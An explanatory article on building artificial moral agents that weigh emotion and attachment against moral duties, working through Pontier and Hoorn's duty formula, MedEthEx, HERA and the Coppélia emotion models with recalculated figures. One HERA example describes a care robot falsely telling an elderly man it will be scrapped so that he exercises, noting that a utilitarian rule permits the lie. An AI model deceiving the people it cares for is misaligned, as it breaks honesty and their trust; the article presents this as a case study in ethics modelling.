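# Combining emotional attachment with moral rules in artificial agents

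## Emotion, attachment, moral rules and the choice of an action

An artificial moral agent is a program or robot that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Some of these agents have one component that judges each possible action by moral rules or duties, and another that represents emotion, empathy or a bond with particular people. When the two components support different actions, the design must determine which one the agent takes.

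Suppose a care robot has looked after one hospital patient for three years and has a long record of her habits, her fears and what calms her. One night smoke fills the corridor, and the robot has time to reach only one of two rooms. Its patient is in one, and in the other are five people who arrived that evening and whom it has never dealt with. A robot that only counts lives would go to the five. A nurse might run to the patient she knows, and many people would find it hard to blame her. A designer could give the robot a counterpart to the nurse's attachment, but would first have to define it and decide where it enters the robot's calculation.

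### Four words for feeling

Affect is the broadest term. It means any feeling-like state in a person, or the variable that represents such a state in a program. Saying that a program has affect does not imply that it feels anything.

*Rethinking Moral Judgment* (Christensen and Gomila, 2026) describes emotions as states of bodily arousal triggered by an event, a thought or the condition of the body. An emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, and it prepares the person to approach something or withdraw from it. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but anger prepares people to approach, while fear prepares them to withdraw.

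Empathy is a response to somebody else's state. Seeing someone in pain makes the observer feel some of that distress and moves them to help. Attachment is a lasting bond to a particular individual, which leads the agent to give more weight to what happens to that individual when making choices. Acting on attachment is a form of partiality, which means giving some people's interests more weight because of one's relationship to them.

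Fear, empathy and attachment would be separate pieces of code in the robot. A "fear" variable might jump when the smoke alarm sounds and decay afterwards. An empathy routine might estimate distress from cries and movements, using the same formula for all six patients. Attachment would be a number stored with one patient's record, and it would remain there even when nothing was wrong. If empathy adds up distress, it sends the robot towards the room with five frightened people in it, while attachment sends it to the other room. Because these mechanisms can lead to different actions, the question of whether the robot should have emotions is too broad to have one answer.

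### Expected utility, duties and constraints

The standard account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. To find the expected utility of an action, one takes the value of each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the value of that outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each life saved has a value of 1. The robot has a 0.9 chance of getting its own patient out, because it knows how to move her. If it goes to the five strangers instead, it has a 0.5 chance of getting them all out and otherwise saves none. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 2.5, so the robot should go to the five.

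The formula does not require the values to be impartial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, someone may prefer to die rather than let his child die, and expected utility theory allows this. But the size of the values matters, not just their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0 and being dry and free 10, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving it wins by 4.4 to 4. Anyone who adds affect to such a sum therefore has to say how much it counts compared with a life, not just that it matters "somewhat". Some philosophers doubt that such a common scale always exists, and the encyclopedia's *Rivals to Expected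 Utility* (2022) lists incommensurable goods as one of four challenges to the theory.

W. D. Ross (1877–1971), a British moral philosopher, thought that the utilitarians of his day left too much out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he recognised five basic duties:

- to keep promises
- to repair wrongs one has done
- to return services one has received
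- to promote the general good
- not to harm others

Ross's "prima facie duties" are considerations that count for or against an act and can be outweighed by others. They do not start with equal weight. Harming someone requires a substantial net benefit to justify it, and duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude also generally outweigh the general good. Those three duties arise from relations between particular people, and Ross insisted that being someone's friend, child or debtor matters in itself to what one ought to do. He also thought that direct devotion to another person has moral worth as a motive. He gave no formula for weighing the duties. He thought people reach a verdict by judgement rather than deduction, so an engineer who turns the duties into numbers is adding something to Ross's theory.

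If someone had promised the robot's patient that the robot would always come for her, that promise would be a reason to go to her. On Ross's view, saving four more lives would probably outweigh it, since breaking a promise can be right when it does enough extra good.

A constraint, by contrast, is a rule that removes an action from consideration whatever its score. Immanuel Kant's ban on lying is the textbook example. He held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding, whereas Ross thought the lie permissible. In a program, a heavy penalty can look like a constraint until enough lives are at stake to outweigh it. A true constraint cannot be outweighed, but two of them can conflict and leave the agent with no permitted action. Ross made his duties outweighable to avoid this problem.

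### The trolley and the footbridge

Much of the evidence on how people combine feelings with rules comes from two hypothetical cases. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can hit a switch that turns it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should hit the switch. In the footbridge case, the trolley again threatens five people, but you are on a bridge above the track next to a large stranger. If you push him off, he will die and his body will stop the trolley. Most people say you should not push him.

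In both cases one person dies and five are saved, so philosophers have looked for a principle that separates them. One candidate is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the man on the side track is just in the way. But in another version of the case, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley would still reach the five if the man's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley then uses him as a means too, and most people still approve.

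The two cases vary how the harm comes about, but everyone in them is a stranger, so attachment is held constant. This limits what we can learn from them about the care robot. The robot's problem also differs because it must decide whom to rescue, not whether to kill someone.

Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, offered a psychological explanation for the different answers instead of a principle. They proposed that the thought of pushing a man to his death stirs more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this emotion accounts for the difference. In two experiments with nine undergraduates each, participants lay in a brain scanner, read 60 dilemmas, and pressed a button to judge each proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train.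 Coders classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm, if the harm fell on a particular person or on members of a particular group, and if it did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. These criteria, which do not concern personal relationships, make the footbridge case personal but not the trolley case.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion, including parts of the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate gyrus. Some areas associated with working memory were less active. In the second experiment, people who judged a personal violation "appropriate" took longer to respond than people who judged it "inappropriate", as one would expect if they had to answer against a feeling. There was no such difference for the other dilemmas.

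People might be slow to give an unpopular answer simply because it is unpopular. To check this, Greene and his co-authors included cases where most people approve of the upsetting act, such as smothering one's own crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find and kill everyone in hiding. People were slow to approve in these cases too. This was a sensible control, but the study had only eighteen participants, and a brain area that responds to emotion may also respond to other things.

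Later work built this into the dual-process theory of moral judgement. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues reported in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) that regions associated with abstract reasoning and control also play a part, and that "cognitive" and emotional processes sometimes compete. In the usual version of the theory, a fast emotional process yields deontological verdicts, which follow a duty or prohibition, and a slow deliberate process yields utilitarian verdicts, which favour the best total outcome. Christensen and Gomila mention, among other evidence for the theory, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in affect, who gave mostly utilitarian answers to both personal and impersonal dilemmas. Someone building a machine could read the theory as a design with one module that counts lives, another that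 supplies the aversion, and a rule that combines them.

### Is it really emotion against reason?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman also distinguishes two systems, but on his account one attaches value directly to actions and the other to outcomes. Knowing that five is more than one does not move people to act unless they also care about the five, so utilitarian judgment involves affect. An aversion that distinguishes pushing from switching must depend on a good deal of information about the two acts, so it involves cognition too.

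He takes the details from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A "model-based" learner uses a causal map of its world to work out where each action leads, much as the expected utility formula prescribes. A "model-free" learner stores only a value for each action in each kind of situation, based on past rewards, with no record of why the action was rewarded. Rats sometimes behave like this. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing even when it is full. In our experience, pushing people has mostly gone badly, unlike flipping switches, so the footbridge case triggers a bad stored value and the trolley case does not.

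Studies of pretend violence provide some evidence that people value actions separately from their outcomes. When people "shoot" someone with a fake gun or hit a plastic doll against a table, their blood vessels constrict in a way associated with aversion. The response is weaker in people who only watch, although neither group expects any harm. Cushman also predicted that pushing a man with one's hands would seem worse than pushing him with one's buttocks, because people usually push with their hands, but he did not test this himself.

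Under his distinction, a model-free care robot rewarded for three years for going to one bedside may assign a high value to going there on any night that resembles the others. Going there in the smoke would look like devotion, but the robot would be acting on past reward, more like the rat at the lever.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, raises a different doubt about whether emotion causes the verdict or arises after the mind has classified the act as wrong. Mikhail (2011), in *Emotion, Neuroscience, and Law*, went through the 25 personal dilemmas of the 2001 study and found that 22 of them describe what a lawyer would class as purposeful battery or intentional homicide. Two more involve rape or sexual battery, and the last is a negligent failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas are batteries, and the rest are a mixture that includes fraud, theft, tax evasion and environmental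 trade-offs. The study may therefore have compared violent crimes, which are naturally more upsetting, with a "disorderly grab bag" of other cases. On his account, an unconscious, rule-like computation identifies the act as battery or murder, and the emotion follows. He had already argued, in *Moral Cognition and Computational Theory* (2007), that the brain data show an association between emotion and some perceived violations, which few people would deny.

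The point about the stimuli seems right, and it seriously weakens the inference from the scans, but it does not establish the opposite order. Patients with prefrontal damage are hard to fit into Mikhail's account, since they presumably still recognise a killing when they read about one, yet their verdicts shift. Perhaps classification comes first and affect then determines how much it counts. The dispute matters to designers because, if Mikhail is right, a program with good enough rules could reproduce human verdicts without an affect variable.

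Christensen and Gomila challenge the link between speed and type of verdict. Their new set of dilemmas controlled for personal force and also for whether the harm was intended, whether it was avoidable and who benefited. People answered on a scale from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). Greene's interaction did not appear. Firm refusals and firm acceptances were both fast, and answers near the middle were slow, whether or not the harm was personal. Christensen and Gomila conclude that slowness is a sign of conflict and cannot be taken as evidence of utilitarian reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which disgust made people more likely to refuse the harm and anger made them more likely to commit it, which suggests that emotion can favour either choice.

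A small study of response times points the same way. In *When I Choose for You* (Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025), 20 people chose on behalf of a person sitting beside them, and the type of choice did not reliably affect how quickly they responded. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Emotion is still linked to moral choices. In Christensen and Gomila's own data, the more arousing people found a dilemma, the more they refused the harm. But the evidence weakens the pairing of emotion with duty and reason with outcomes, and so weakens the blueprint that relies on it.

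### Predicting people and choosing well

All of these are theories about what people do. Greene and his co-authors called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Work on artificial agents is often less careful about this distinction, because the same program can serve as a model that predicts what people choose or as a machine that is supposed to choose well.

The two aims need different tests. A predictive model fails when its answers differ from people's answers. If disgust and anger push people's verdicts in opposite directions, a good predictive model must include both. The designer of a care robot would need a further reason to include them. A robot that leaves five strangers in the smoke might model a devoted nurse very well and still be a bad rescue robot.

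Wiedemann and colleagues show how easily research can move from describing human judgement to recommending how machines should choose. In their experiment, people made more rule-based choices in dilemmas about personal relationships than in the comparison category, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. They present the study as a baseline of human judgement, and then hope that this line of work will guide the development of "ethically aligned AI systems". Using the baseline as guidance requires the further premise that a machine ought to choose as these people chose.

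The premise has some support in Ross, who treated the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, comparable to observations in a science. But he allowed that some convictions are illusory and that we should drop them when they conflict with others that hold up better under reflection. An argument for a design can start from a match with what people say, but the match alone doesn't justify the design.

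### Where affect can enter

A designer can put affect in any of four places in a decision procedure, and the procedure behaves differently depending on the place. The invented numbers from the ward (0.9 for the known patient, 2.5 for the five strangers) illustrate these differences.

A program can account for affect by estimating the feelings each action would produce in it and adding a number for them to the action's score. Moral Coppélia combines such a number with a score for moral duties. For the robot to go to its patient, the difference in this number would have to favour that action by more than 1.6.

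Affect can also be represented as a weight on persons. The program multiplies what happens to a patient by a closeness weight, which grows with the robot's bond to her. The robot then goes to its patient once her weight passes about 2.8. Unlike this weight, a fixed bonus has more influence when the robot can do less good. Suppose thick smoke cuts every chance of success to a tenth of what it was. The weight needed to change the choice is still about 2.8, but a fixed bonus now needs to exceed only 0.16, so a bonus of 1, which made no difference before, determines the choice.

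Affect can work as a switch between rules. Above some threshold of fear or attachment, the program stops comparing totals and follows a different rule, perhaps "never leave a patient in your charge". The designer doesn't have to decide how much a feeling counts against a life, but near the threshold a tiny change in fear or attachment can send the robot to the other room.

Finally, affect can enter as a learned reward. The agent picks up its preferences from training signals, much as in Cushman's model-free system. *Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, by May and colleagues, describes a similar shift in the study of human brains, towards theories that explain moral learning in terms of reward and valuation. Since nobody has written down a bonus or a weight, a designer who wanted to know how strongly such a robot favoured its patient would have to simulate the fire repeatedly, adding strangers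 to the other room until the robot changed direction.

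## Turning moral duties into a score

A program that weighs feelings against duties first needs a number for the duties. Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) replaced that judgement with a formula for medical decisions. The formula later became the moral part of Moral Coppélia.

Their program considers three duties from medical ethics. Autonomy is the duty to respect the patient's own decision, non-maleficence is the duty to avoid harm to the patient, and beneficence is the duty to do the patient good. For each possible action, the program stores a belief about how well the action serves each duty, from −1 (it works fully against the duty) to 1 (it serves the duty fully). It multiplies each belief by the importance of the duty and adds up the results:

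$$M(A)=1\cdot b_{\text{aut}}(A)+0.74\cdot b_{\text{nonmal}}(A)+0.52\cdot b_{\text{ben}}(A)$$

Pontier and Hoorn also wanted the program never to question the decision of a fully autonomous patient, so they added a rule that gives an action 2 extra points if its autonomy belief is exactly 1. The program picks the action with the highest total.

### Six patients who refuse treatment

In all six test cases, a patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

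In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because he has an irrational fear of medicines. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. Trying again to persuade him scores 1 for non-maleficence and 1 for beneficence, but −0.5 for autonomy because it goes against his stated wishes. Accepting his refusal scores −1 for non-maleficence and −1 for beneficence, and only 0.5 for autonomy because he is deciding out of fear.

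$$M(\text{try again})=-0.5+0.74+0.52=0.76$$

$$M(\text{accept})=0.5-0.74-0.52=-0.76$$

The worker should try again. (Pontier and Hoorn round the second figure to −0.8.)

Another patient refuses the same antibiotic for the same kind of infection, but he does so because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again still scores 0.76. Accepting his refusal now gets the full 1 for autonomy, so its sum is 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26. The program would therefore try again if not for the bonus of 2, which raises the score for accepting to 1.74. Pontier and Hoorn print 1.70, apparently because they rounded −0.26 to −0.3 before adding the bonus.

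These are the results for all six cases, recalculated from the formula:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.76 | −0.76 | Try again |
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious beliefs | 0.76 | 1.74 | Accept |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, religious beliefs | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
| Relief for the symptoms of a passing virus, false rumours | −0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
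| Chemotherapy for a few more months of life, false belief that he has no cancer | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, depression | 0.02 | −0.02 | Try again |

The published figures for the virus and the facial growth are off by 0.02, but this does not change either answer.

### What the agreement shows

Pontier and Hoorn compared the program's choices with the verdicts of the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in *Deciding for Others* (1989), and all six matched. But they also took the program's beliefs from Buchanan and Brock's analysis. A person had judged that the frightened patient was only partly autonomous and the religious patient fully so before the program did any arithmetic. The two life-saving antibiotic cases differ only in the number for autonomy.

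That number is open to dispute. A fully autonomous decision has to be free of outside pressure, and Pontier and Hoorn themselves ask whether a religious leader might be influencing the patient. If so, and if his autonomy belief drops to 0.5, his case has the same numbers as the frightened patient's and the program tries again. The hardest part of the problem is therefore setting the input values. The agreement shows that one short formula can match all six expert verdicts, but it doesn't show that the program could reach a seventh by itself.

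The six cases also constrain the weights only loosely. With autonomy at 1 and the bonus at 2, the formula gets every case right as long as the beneficence weight is between 0.5 and 1 and the two smaller weights add up to between 1 and 1.75. Setting non-maleficence to 0.6 and beneficence to 0.9 reverses their order but still matches the ethicists in all six cases. The actual beneficence weight of 0.52 is barely above the minimum, which is why the facial growth case is nearly a tie.

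Finally, each case has only one patient, whereas the care robot in the burning ward had to choose between one patient and five. These tests therefore do not show how to add up duties across people. Pontier and Hoorn left out justice, the fourth standard duty of medical ethics, because the dilemmas they took from Buchanan and Brock do not involve it.

### Learning the rule from cases

A designer can give a program cases with agreed answers and have it find a rule that fits them, instead of choosing weights. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program built this way for the same kind of dilemma.

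Anderson and colleagues had started with a simpler program, Jeremy, which adds up pleasure. Its user rates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and sums the results for everyone affected, so it can weigh effects on one person against effects on five. Anderson and colleagues gave up the underlying theory because it can permit killing one person to save five, but they kept the practice of rating things by degree.

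MedEthEx rates each action on the three duties that Pontier and Hoorn later used. For non-maleficence, a score of 2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, 1 means it will probably prevent some harm, and a negative score means it will probably cause preventable harm. The program learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Anderson and colleagues gave it four cases with the correct answers as positive examples, and the same four with the answers reversed as negative examples.

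The program produced four conditions, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them. For example, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on non-maleficence and no more than 2 lower on autonomy, regardless of beneficence. Together, the conditions mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. This rule settles all 18 cases that the ratings allow for this dilemma.

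There is good reason to use conditions here instead of weights. Anderson and colleagues argued that linear weights cannot capture how the duties relate, and two of the six patients prove it. Let $a$, $n$ and $b$ be the weights of autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, with $a$ positive. The formula tries again with the chemotherapy patient only if $n+b>a$. Without a bonus, it accepts the religious patient's refusal of the life-saving antibiotic only if $1.5a>2n+2b$, or $n+b<0.75a$. No weights can satisfy both inequalities. Pontier and Hoorn acknowledged that they had to add the bonus to fit the religious patient.

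The two programs are also less independent than they look. MedEthEx's four training cases are all among the six test cases, and Pontier and Hoorn's beliefs for them are exactly half of MedEthEx's ratings. Pontier and Hoorn justified their ranking of the duties by citing a consensus in medical ethics reported in later work by the Andersons. That consensus matches the rule MedEthEx learned, so four of the test cases seem to have helped shape the ranking they were supposed to test.

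Even so, the weighted sum differs from the learned rule in one of the 18 cases. In that case, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to some preventable harm, but the treatment would not otherwise improve his life. Under the learned rule, the worker should try again, but the formula gives trying again a score of −0.5 + 0.37 = −0.13 and accepting the refusal a score of 0.13. To correct this, non-maleficence would need a higher weight than autonomy, but Pontier and Hoorn gave autonomy the highest weight because they considered it the most important duty.

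Learning has its own weaknesses. Anderson and colleagues point out that the program can learn a principle only where experts agree on the answers, and that it applies the principle's conditions to untested cases until somebody finds a counterexample. It also needs a person to rate the duties. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making in the Health-Care Sector* describes a medical advisory program that starts from facts of the case, such as the patient's age, and links them in a trained causal graph called a fuzzy cognitive map. The program therefore does some of the interpretation that the user would otherwise do.

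### A bonus is not a constraint

The bonus was meant to prevent a fully autonomous decision from being overridden, but the program just adds 2 points to the action's score. An action that fully respects autonomy can score as low as 1.74. An alternative that gets 1 for each of the other two duties earns 1.26 from them, so it wins if its autonomy belief is above 0.48.

Suppose the religious patient's family could plead with him until he agreed to take the antibiotic. He would be consenting under pressure, and a designer might rate this option at 0.6 for autonomy. It would then score 1.86, more than accepting his refusal. The problem doesn't appear in the six tests because the only alternative to accepting a refusal in them is trying again, which always has an autonomy belief of −0.5 and so can't score more than 0.76.

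A bonus of 2.52 would close this gap, because no action with less than full autonomy could then score as high. But the designer would have to recalculate the bonus after adding another term to the sum, such as a fourth duty or the agent's feelings. A larger bonus also would not remove the jump at the top of the scale. If the religious patient's autonomy belief were 0.99 instead of 1, accepting would score −0.27 and the program would try again.

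It is unclear whether the gap should be closed. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations in Clinical Settings* argues that these duties have no fixed order of priority, and that a high enough risk of serious and irreversible harm can outweigh autonomy. Pontier and Hoorn, who also have doubts, suspect that most laypeople might question a refusal of life-saving medicine. They also note that the program would assign a fully autonomous request for euthanasia the same beliefs as the religious refusal, and so would favour granting it, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries.

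A designer who does want a true constraint can use a logical check instead. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library that represents a situation as a network of true-or-false variables, with equations for what causes what. Each ethical principle is a logical formula, and an action is permissible if it satisfies the formula. The library includes a utilitarian principle and the principle of double effect, which in their version sets five conditions:

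- the act itself is good or neutral
- the agent intends no bad consequence
- the agent intends some good consequence
- no bad consequence is a means to a good one
- the good outweighs the bad

One of their examples is a care robot that wants an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, and he starts exercising. The false belief has a value of −1 and his health has a value of 5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie. The principle of double effect forbids it, however high the value of his health, because the false belief is the means by which he becomes healthy.

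This check also depends on how someone has described the case. In another example, a crew can throw the biggest person off an overloaded boat to save the other three. The principle of double effect permits this because, in the equations, throwing him overboard keeps the boat afloat and his death is a further effect that contributes nothing to the rescue. Many people would object that this separates his death from the act too conveniently.

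HERA also does not always narrow the robot's choice to one action. Its Pareto principle rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the trolley case, it permits both hitting the switch and doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues see some value in disagreement between principles, since a robot could take it as a reason to hesitate and ask a person, but the care robot in the smoke would not have time to do so.

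### Splitting autonomy in two

The frightened patient and the religious patient are equally free to refuse, but they differ in how well they are able to make the decision. A single autonomy number doesn't show this difference. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, therefore split autonomy into two factors. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference by others. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice. Both run from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies them:

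$$\text{Autonomy}=\text{Positive autonomy}\times\text{Negative autonomy}$$

The two factors are multiplied, so the product is zero if either factor is zero. A person who understands everything but has no say is not autonomous, and neither is a person who is unrestrained but cannot think the choice through. If the factors were added instead, a high value for one could make up for the absence of the other.

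Positive autonomy is information, cognitive functioning and reflection multiplied together. Negative autonomy is instead a weighted sum of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy, because someone who loses their privacy may still have a good deal of control over their life.

Because the components are multiplied, small shortfalls accumulate. A patient who scores 0.8 on each of information, cognitive functioning and reflection has a positive autonomy of only 0.51. If others also interfere a little, so that negative autonomy is 0.8, the total falls to 0.41. A total of exactly 1 would require perfect values on all six components, so the earlier bonus would almost never apply. Pontier and colleagues give the formula without it.

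The split also makes it possible to defend coercion in the name of autonomy. To use invented numbers, an addicted patient living at home might have a negative autonomy of 0.9 and a positive autonomy of 0.2, for a product of 0.18. Compulsory treatment cuts his negative autonomy to 0.3, so the product drops to 0.06. If he leaves treatment with a negative autonomy of 0.9 and a positive autonomy of 0.7, it rises to 0.63. The formula contains no term for time, so whether treatment scores better than leaving him at home depends on when the program measures the result, and a designer who looks only at the end could justify a great deal of coercion.

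*Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* reports that a system with this split matched the judge's decision in several medical law cases. According to Pontier and colleagues, who tested the model on Dutch cases, judicial coercion sometimes seemed justified because long-term positive autonomy mattered more than short-term negative autonomy. As with the six patients, the strength of this evidence depends on who chose the input values and whether they already knew the verdict.

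Designers must also decide how much authority the score should have. Pontier and Hoorn thought that in a medical decision-support system, moral reasoning should always have the final say. For a companion robot or a virtual character, they suggested giving it somewhat less weight and perhaps treating moral goals like any other goals, partly because people can find morally perfect characters boring. Moral Coppélia follows the second suggestion, so its duty score is one term in a sum that also includes the agent's own goals and its expected feelings.

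## Adding the agent's expected feelings to the score

The emotional half of Moral Coppélia comes from an older program, Silicon Coppélia, named after a dancing doll that a man falls in love with. Johan Hoorn and his co-workers based it on their research into how people respond to film heroes, game characters and robots. They had found that people can feel drawn to a character and put off by it at the same time. Silicon Coppélia makes an artificial agent respond to people in a similar way, and these responses influence how it treats them.

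*Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process* (Hoorn, Baier and colleagues, 2021) sets out the whole process in equations. This version rates a person's features as morally good or bad but doesn't score the agent's own actions against a list of duties, so it shows how the emotion model behaves on its own.

### Involvement and distance

The agent starts with a few features of the person it has met. Each feature gets eight weights between 0 and 1, for how good, bad, beautiful, ugly, realistic and unrealistic it is, and for how much it is an aid or an obstacle to the agent. Opposite weights don't have to add up to 1, because the model uses fuzzy sets, which a thing can belong to by degrees.

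In Hoorn and colleagues' worked example, the agent plays Alice, a lonely plastic surgeon who meets Bob, a handsome man with a suspicious mole. The mole gets 0.8 as an aid, since Alice can treat it, and 0.2 as an obstacle, since she would not date a patient. Alice is at work, so Bob's looks get half the weight of the mole.

The agent then compares the features with its goals. Alice's goals are to cure people and to find an attractive partner. A feature is relevant if it allows an action that affects an important goal, and its valence depends on whether the effect is good or bad for that goal. The agent also estimates how similar the person is to itself.

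Two feelings come out of this comparison. Involvement is a warm feeling that inclines the agent to approach the person, and distance is a cold feeling that inclines it to keep away. The program computes each as a weighted sum of 26 terms, which include the person's beauty, the relevance and valence of the feature, and products such as relevance times similarity. Both feelings can be high at once. The program combines involvement $I$ and distance $D$ into a trade-off:

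$$T=k\max(I,D)+(1-k)\,\frac{I+D}{2}$$

The number $k$ is a parameter of the agent. If $k$ is 0.5, an involvement of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2 give a trade-off of 0.65. Swapping the two values also gives 0.65, so the trade-off measures how strongly the agent responds to someone, whether it likes them or not. The program uses the trade-off, together with how useful the person seems, to pick the feature it will act on.

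Whether the agent feels warm or cold becomes important when it picks an action. The program sorts actions into four types and scores each type differently. In the table, $u$ is the action's utility for the agent's own goals, and all the weights are set to 1 for simplicity:

| Type of action | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive approach | Pay a compliment | $I+(1-D)+u$ |
| Negative approach | Criticise | $(1-I)+D+u$ |
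| Avoid | Turn away | $(1-I)+D+u$ |
| Change the other person | Teach | $I+D+u$ |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that involvement is 0.7, distance is 0.2 and every action has a utility of 0.5. A positive approach then scores 2.0, the highest of the four actions. If distance rises to 0.6, a positive approach falls to 1.6 and changing the person scores highest, at 1.8. An agent with mixed feelings about someone therefore tends to try to improve them. Criticism and avoidance tie here only because the weights are equal. In the full model, the agent's character sets the weights and so determines which of the two it prefers.

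### What happens when goals have low priority

In a simulation experiment, Hoorn and colleagues found that the agent made decisions based on biases when its goals had low priority. This probably follows from the equations, which define the utility of an action for a goal as the agent's belief that the action serves the goal, multiplied by its ambition to reach the goal. When ambition is close to zero, utility is too, so involvement and distance decide the choice.

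Suppose a care robot has an involvement of 0.3 and a distance of 0.7 towards a patient. It believes that treating her serves its goal of curing people to a degree of 0.9, and that avoiding her works against the goal to the same degree. If $a$ is its ambition to cure people, the scores are:

$$\text{treat}=0.3+0.3+0.9a=0.6+0.9a$$

$$\text{avoid}=0.7+0.7-0.9a=1.4-0.9a$$

With an ambition of 1, treating her scores 1.5 and avoiding her scores 0.5. With an ambition of 0.2, treating her scores 0.78 and avoiding her scores 1.22. The choice changes at an ambition of about 0.44. This example holds involvement and distance fixed, but in the full model a lower ambition would change them too. Since beauty and similarity affect both feelings, a robot with weak goals could neglect patients because of how they look. To prevent this, a designer could raise the priority of the goal or remove beauty from the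 sum.

Involvement also differs from attachment. It depends on the features the agent notices, so two patients with the same features produce the same involvement, even if the agent has looked after one of them for three years. A designer could add that history as a feature, because the model accepts anything the agent knows about a person. But the 2021 model covers encounters with only one other person, so an agent using it could not choose between one patient and five.

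### From present feelings to expected feelings

The first program to join this emotion model to the duty score kept involvement and distance. Every action had a level of positivity and a level of negativity. As Pontier and colleagues describe it, the agent preferred actions whose positivity was close to its involvement and whose negativity was close to its distance. It first adjusted both feelings by a bias that stood for its personality. One can write the match for positivity as:

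$$1-\lvert \text{positivity}(A)-I\rvert$$

This rule makes the agent's kindness proportional to its present feeling. If involvement is 0.4, an action with a positivity of 0.4 matches perfectly, while a kinder action with a positivity of 0.9 scores only 0.5. For the agent to choose the kinder action, the duty score or the agent's own goals would have to make up the difference.

Pontier and colleagues noted that the agent in this design also had no beliefs about which emotions an action would bring. It influenced its emotions only indirectly, by pursuing goals it had anyway. In the 2014 version of Moral Coppélia, they therefore added situation selection, a strategy from the psychology of emotion regulation in which people choose situations partly for how they expect to feel in them.

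For each action and each emotion, the program now stores a belief about the level of emotion the action will bring. In their example, a value of 0.6 for shoplifting and excitement means that the agent believes shoplifting will bring an excitement of 0.6. Emotions also persist, so the program mixes this belief with the agent's current emotion:

$$E_i(A)=(1-\beta)\,B_i(A)+\beta\,C_i$$

Here $E_i(A)$ is the expected level of emotion $i$ after action $A$, $B_i(A)$ is the stored belief, and $C_i$ is the current level. The persistence factor $\beta$ is the share of the current emotion that carries over.

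The program then compares the expected level with the level the agent desires, $G_i$. It weights the gaps, adds them up and subtracts the total from 1:

$$S(A)=1-\sum_i w_i\,\lvert G_i-E_i(A)\rvert$$

$S(A)$ is the emotional-state term, which rewards actions that should bring the agent's emotions near their desired levels. It enters the final sum with the duty score $M(A)$ and the expected utility for the agent's own goals $U(A)$:

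$$\text{Satisfaction}(A)=w_{\text{mor}}M(A)+w_{\text{eu}}U(A)+w_{\text{emo}}S(A)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest expected satisfaction. Pontier and colleagues describe the duty score as expected utility for everyone, so the agent uses the first two terms to compare what is good for everyone with what it wants for itself.

### Why the gap has to be absolute

The bars in the formula for $S(A)$ mean that only the size of the gap counts. The 2014 paper appears to omit them, although its text refers to the "discrepancy" between desired and expected emotions. Without the bars, the agent would seek out guilt. If its desired guilt is 0 and its expected guilt is 0.9, the formula gives 1 − (0 − 0.9) = 1.9, which is also outside the range of 0 to 1 that Pontier and colleagues set for the term.

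Without the absolute-value bars, the desired levels would not affect the choice. They are the same for every action, so they would cancel when the program compares two actions, and the agent would prefer the action that brings more of every emotion. Pontier and colleagues almost certainly intended the absolute difference, and anyone who rebuilds the system should use it.

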